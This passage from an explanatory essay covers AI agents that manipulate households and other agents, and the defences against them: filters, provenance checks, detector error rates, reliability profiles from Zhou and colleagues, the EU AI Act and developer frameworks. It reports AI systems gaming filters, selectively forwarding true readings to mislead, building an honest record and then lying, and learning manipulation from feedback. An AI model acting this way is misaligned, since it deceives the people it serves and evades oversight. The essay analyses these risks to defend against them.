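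A simple filter is useful as a first step even if it doesn't catch everything. Checking a claim about a fire against a temperature sensor takes little effort and stops a lie that could panic forty households, which leaves more time to review subtler messages. But a sender that learns from results may switch to whatever the filter misses, as the booking assistant did when it stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them. Readers may also trust a message more because it passed the filter, especially if it carries a tag such as "Community-approved message".

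### Disclosure, records and limits in the channel

The AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, and requires labels on deepfakes. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, treats these notices as a way to reduce deception but accepts that some content may still distort people's behaviour despite a notice. The households in the example already know that a language model writes to them. They would benefit more from knowing that it earns a point for every home that cuts back, and how it picks its readings.

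Readers also need to know whether ten accounts belong to ten senders or one. Schroeder and colleagues propose passkeys and cryptographic attestations, which are signed digital statements that let a platform check where an account comes from. They acknowledge that millions of people lack formal identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. These drawbacks are smaller for household agents, since each one already belongs to an address with a meter.

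A platform that records which agent saw which message can trace a false alarm through the agents that repeated it and send them all a correction, but the same records show what everyone reads. The European Commission says that a provider's checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of the organisations that use its system. Schroeder and colleagues want any detector of coordinated accounts to have an explicit democratic mandate and independent audits. They also suggest an optional "AI shield", a program that scores posts on the user's own device and labels suspicious ones.

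Detectors will also flag genuine users. Suppose a platform has ten million genuine accounts and ten thousand run by a covert campaign. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts will flag 100,000 of them, so even if it also finds every campaign account, ten of every eleven flagged accounts will be genuine. Attackers could exploit these errors to discredit real critics. Labeling posts for readers to check therefore does less damage than automatic bans.

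Limiting how often a sender can contact people would reduce nagging and fatigue. In a simulation by He and colleagues, posting less often removed nearly all of a campaign's effect, though real people may respond differently. But a limit of one message per evening would also prevent a coordinator from correcting a forecast that turned out to be wrong. An exception for corrections would help only if someone checked that the messages sent under it were corrections.

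### Agents that remember who was right

A household agent with access to the load data can check a claim about the load. When it can't check, it can still consider how reliable the sender has been. Small models tend to ignore such records when they see them together with their peers' answers. Zhou and colleagues designed Epistemic Context Learning to correct this by splitting the task in two:

1. The model sees only the record of earlier rounds and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability.
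2. The model then sees the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the original record, and gives its own answer.

Because the model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, a confident answer can't affect which peers it rates as reliable. In one version, the model must also name the most reliable peer, and small models are rewarded in training for naming the right one. When Zhou and colleagues gave a small model this reward without splitting the task, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. With the split, accuracy rose to 81.1%.

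In a harder test, one of four peers always gave the right answer and the other three deliberately gave wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when the peers gave answers without explanations.

| Model | Alone | With peers' answers | With profiles as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
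| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% |

Only the smallest of these models had special training for the task. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%, though the difference was four questions out of forty. The benefit was less consistent when the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly. In one such test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

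These tests suit the method well because one peer is always right and its record shows it. Zhou and colleagues also reversed the roles so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. They take this to confirm that the model uses the records. The drop also shows how much damage a sender could do by building a record of honesty and then lying when it would gain the most. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that trust could become a route for manipulation, and they leave changes in a peer's reliability to future work.

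A record also has to include what happened after each message, not only whether the message was true. The coordinator that forwards three high readings has never made a false statement, so its accuracy record would be perfect. Under the odds given earlier, though, it can send its warning on 70% of normal nights. An agent that could see those outcomes would learn that a warning means little, and so could detect selective truth without anyone having to analyse the text.

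However, the agent has to find out which nights were normal. If all forty households obey the warning, the line holds whether or not there would have been a shortage, and the coordinator can claim that it prevented one. The agents need an independent measurement, such as a forecast of demand that doesn't assume anyone will cut back. Otherwise, some of them would sometimes have to ignore the warning, which is risky if the shortage is real.

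Making an agent generally wary takes only a line in its instructions, which is easier than giving it a record of individual senders. But such an instruction can also make the agent reject most valid corrections, as happened with Llama 3.3 70B in tests by Basta and colleagues. A record at least lets the agent be wary of some senders and open to others.

### Independent judgement before discussion

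A crowd can judge better than an expert, but Schroeder and colleagues stress that this depends on people judging independently. A group can protect some of that independence by having each member record an answer before reading anyone else's.

If five household agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all read a false alarm first and believe it, the majority will be wrong. Recording the agents' first answers, before they read any messages, preserves the better judgement even if every agent later changes its mind. It also helps the operator spot suspicious reversals. If thirty of forty agents reverse their answers after one message, someone should look at that message before the group acts on it.

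However, the coordinator may have information that no household has, and a vote taken before it shares that information would not take it into account. The agents should therefore be free to revise their answers, and a large shift should trigger a check instead of an automatic veto. Even a short check delays the response, which matters if the transformer really is on fire.

Recording agents' answers before they communicate does little if the agents reason alike. Zhou and colleagues found that two Gemini models gained little from their peers when the strongest peer was also a Gemini model, and suspect that its answers contained no new information for them. Forty agents built on one language model may likewise all make the same mistake before they communicate. Using different models and data reduces this risk, but it costs more to run and may add lower-quality sources.

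An operator can also add an honest opponent, although the experiments with two persuaders suggest that agents may then waver instead of reaching a sound view. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that defensive AI agents intervene only where there is evidence of manipulation, label what they write, and work under human oversight. Too many such agents on a platform could drown out the people they are meant to protect. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience as people come to depend on AI agents for knowledge.

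### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a manipulative AI system only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
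- The resulting decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how its rules take effect, but the four conditions still apply.

The European Commission holds in its non-binding guidelines that no human needs to intend the manipulation, even though the ban uses the word "purposefully". The ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its data or by exploiting human feedback during training. It doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Commission also cites a consumer law ruling that accurate information can mislead, depending on how a company presents it. The law can therefore cover the three selected readings,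 which a filter for false claims can't catch.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. The Commission gives bruises and "temporary discomfort" as examples of harm that is too minor. A household that turns off its air conditioning for one evening because of a false alarm has probably suffered only temporary discomfort. The harm could be significant if the heat put an older resident in hospital, or if the coordinator repeated the alarm all summer across a large population, because the Commission also considers vulnerability, scale and cumulative effects.

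There has been little chance to test any of this. The ban has applied since February 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban became enforceable a year earlier, but found that no authority had announced any action by the end of the ban's first year. Most member states that took part in the Commission's consultation saw no need to change the list of bans. Just over 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed new bans, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. It plans to keep monitoring addictive design and AI companions.

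The EU's Code of Practice applies before a model has harmed anyone. It is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act, as the chairs who led its drafting explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and must keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Because providers make this assessment themselves, the result depends heavily on how they measure manipulation.

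China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, a lower threshold than significant harm. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

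All these rules concern influence on people. Article 5 refers to distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", the Code's description of harmful manipulation concerns human behaviour and beliefs, and the Chinese draft covered emotional interaction with human users. But a coordinator could deceive a household's agent without any person reading the message or making a decision. A lawyer could argue that the agent's decision counts as its owner's, but the wording of Article 5 doesn't settle this. If courts reject the argument, a company could avoid the ban by aiming its false alarms at people's agents. The owner would then have to rely on other law, such as fraud or contract law.

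### What developers promise

Three leading developers have approached manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability that call for extra safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing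 how it is influencing someone.

A coordinator for forty households would fall far below a threshold for severe harm. Rules on misuse could apply to it, but only if someone noticed and reported it. Anthropic's disclosure test applies to a single message. It catches the three selected readings because the coordinator's method stops working once the households know about it, but the test only works if the model follows it and keeps following it after any further training on users' approval.

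### Who writes the rules

Whoever writes the rules for an influencer also steers the population. In the first simulation of de Curtò and de Zarzà, a ban on appeals to fear led both filtered selectors to send a moral appeal every time, so the experimenters had in effect chosen what the whole society would hear. They had also decided that more cooperation was the goal. A real electricity company might want households to cut back so that it can postpone buying a bigger line, and some households might have good reasons to refuse.

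Without rules, the steering would continue, because the company that runs the coordinator would decide everything alone. But this doesn't show that any particular set of rules is legitimate. Defenders of such rules offer three kinds of justification.

One safeguard is consent. For example, the European Commission doesn't regard a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language as manipulative if it is transparent and users freely choose it. Households could similarly agree in spring that the coordinator may nag them in July. Consent works best when it is specific and easy to refuse. It is weaker when one resident signs for a whole family, or when the coordinator's own messages persuaded people to sign.

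Another safeguard is contestability, which means the people affected can challenge a message or rule and get it changed. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities. But people can't complain about influence they haven't noticed. They need records of what the coordinator sent and left out, so contestability depends on the same logs that put privacy at risk.

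The third justification, which draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, is that rules for everyone should rest on reasons that people with different values could accept. "Send all ten readings" meets this standard well, because it binds the coordinator in the same way whether its goal is for households to use more power or less. A rule that permits moral appeals but bans fear is harder to defend, since people disagree about morality and some fears are justified. Even when people widely accept a rule, they can dispute how it applies, for example whether a forecast was misleading or just wrong.

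These justifications are stronger if the company that profits from cooperation neither writes the rules nor judges complaints. Schroeder and colleagues propose an international observatory for influence campaigns, with a board of rotating government delegates, independent technologists, data engineers and civil society groups. For forty households, a much smaller body could be enough, such as a few elected residents who can read the message log and suspend the coordinator.
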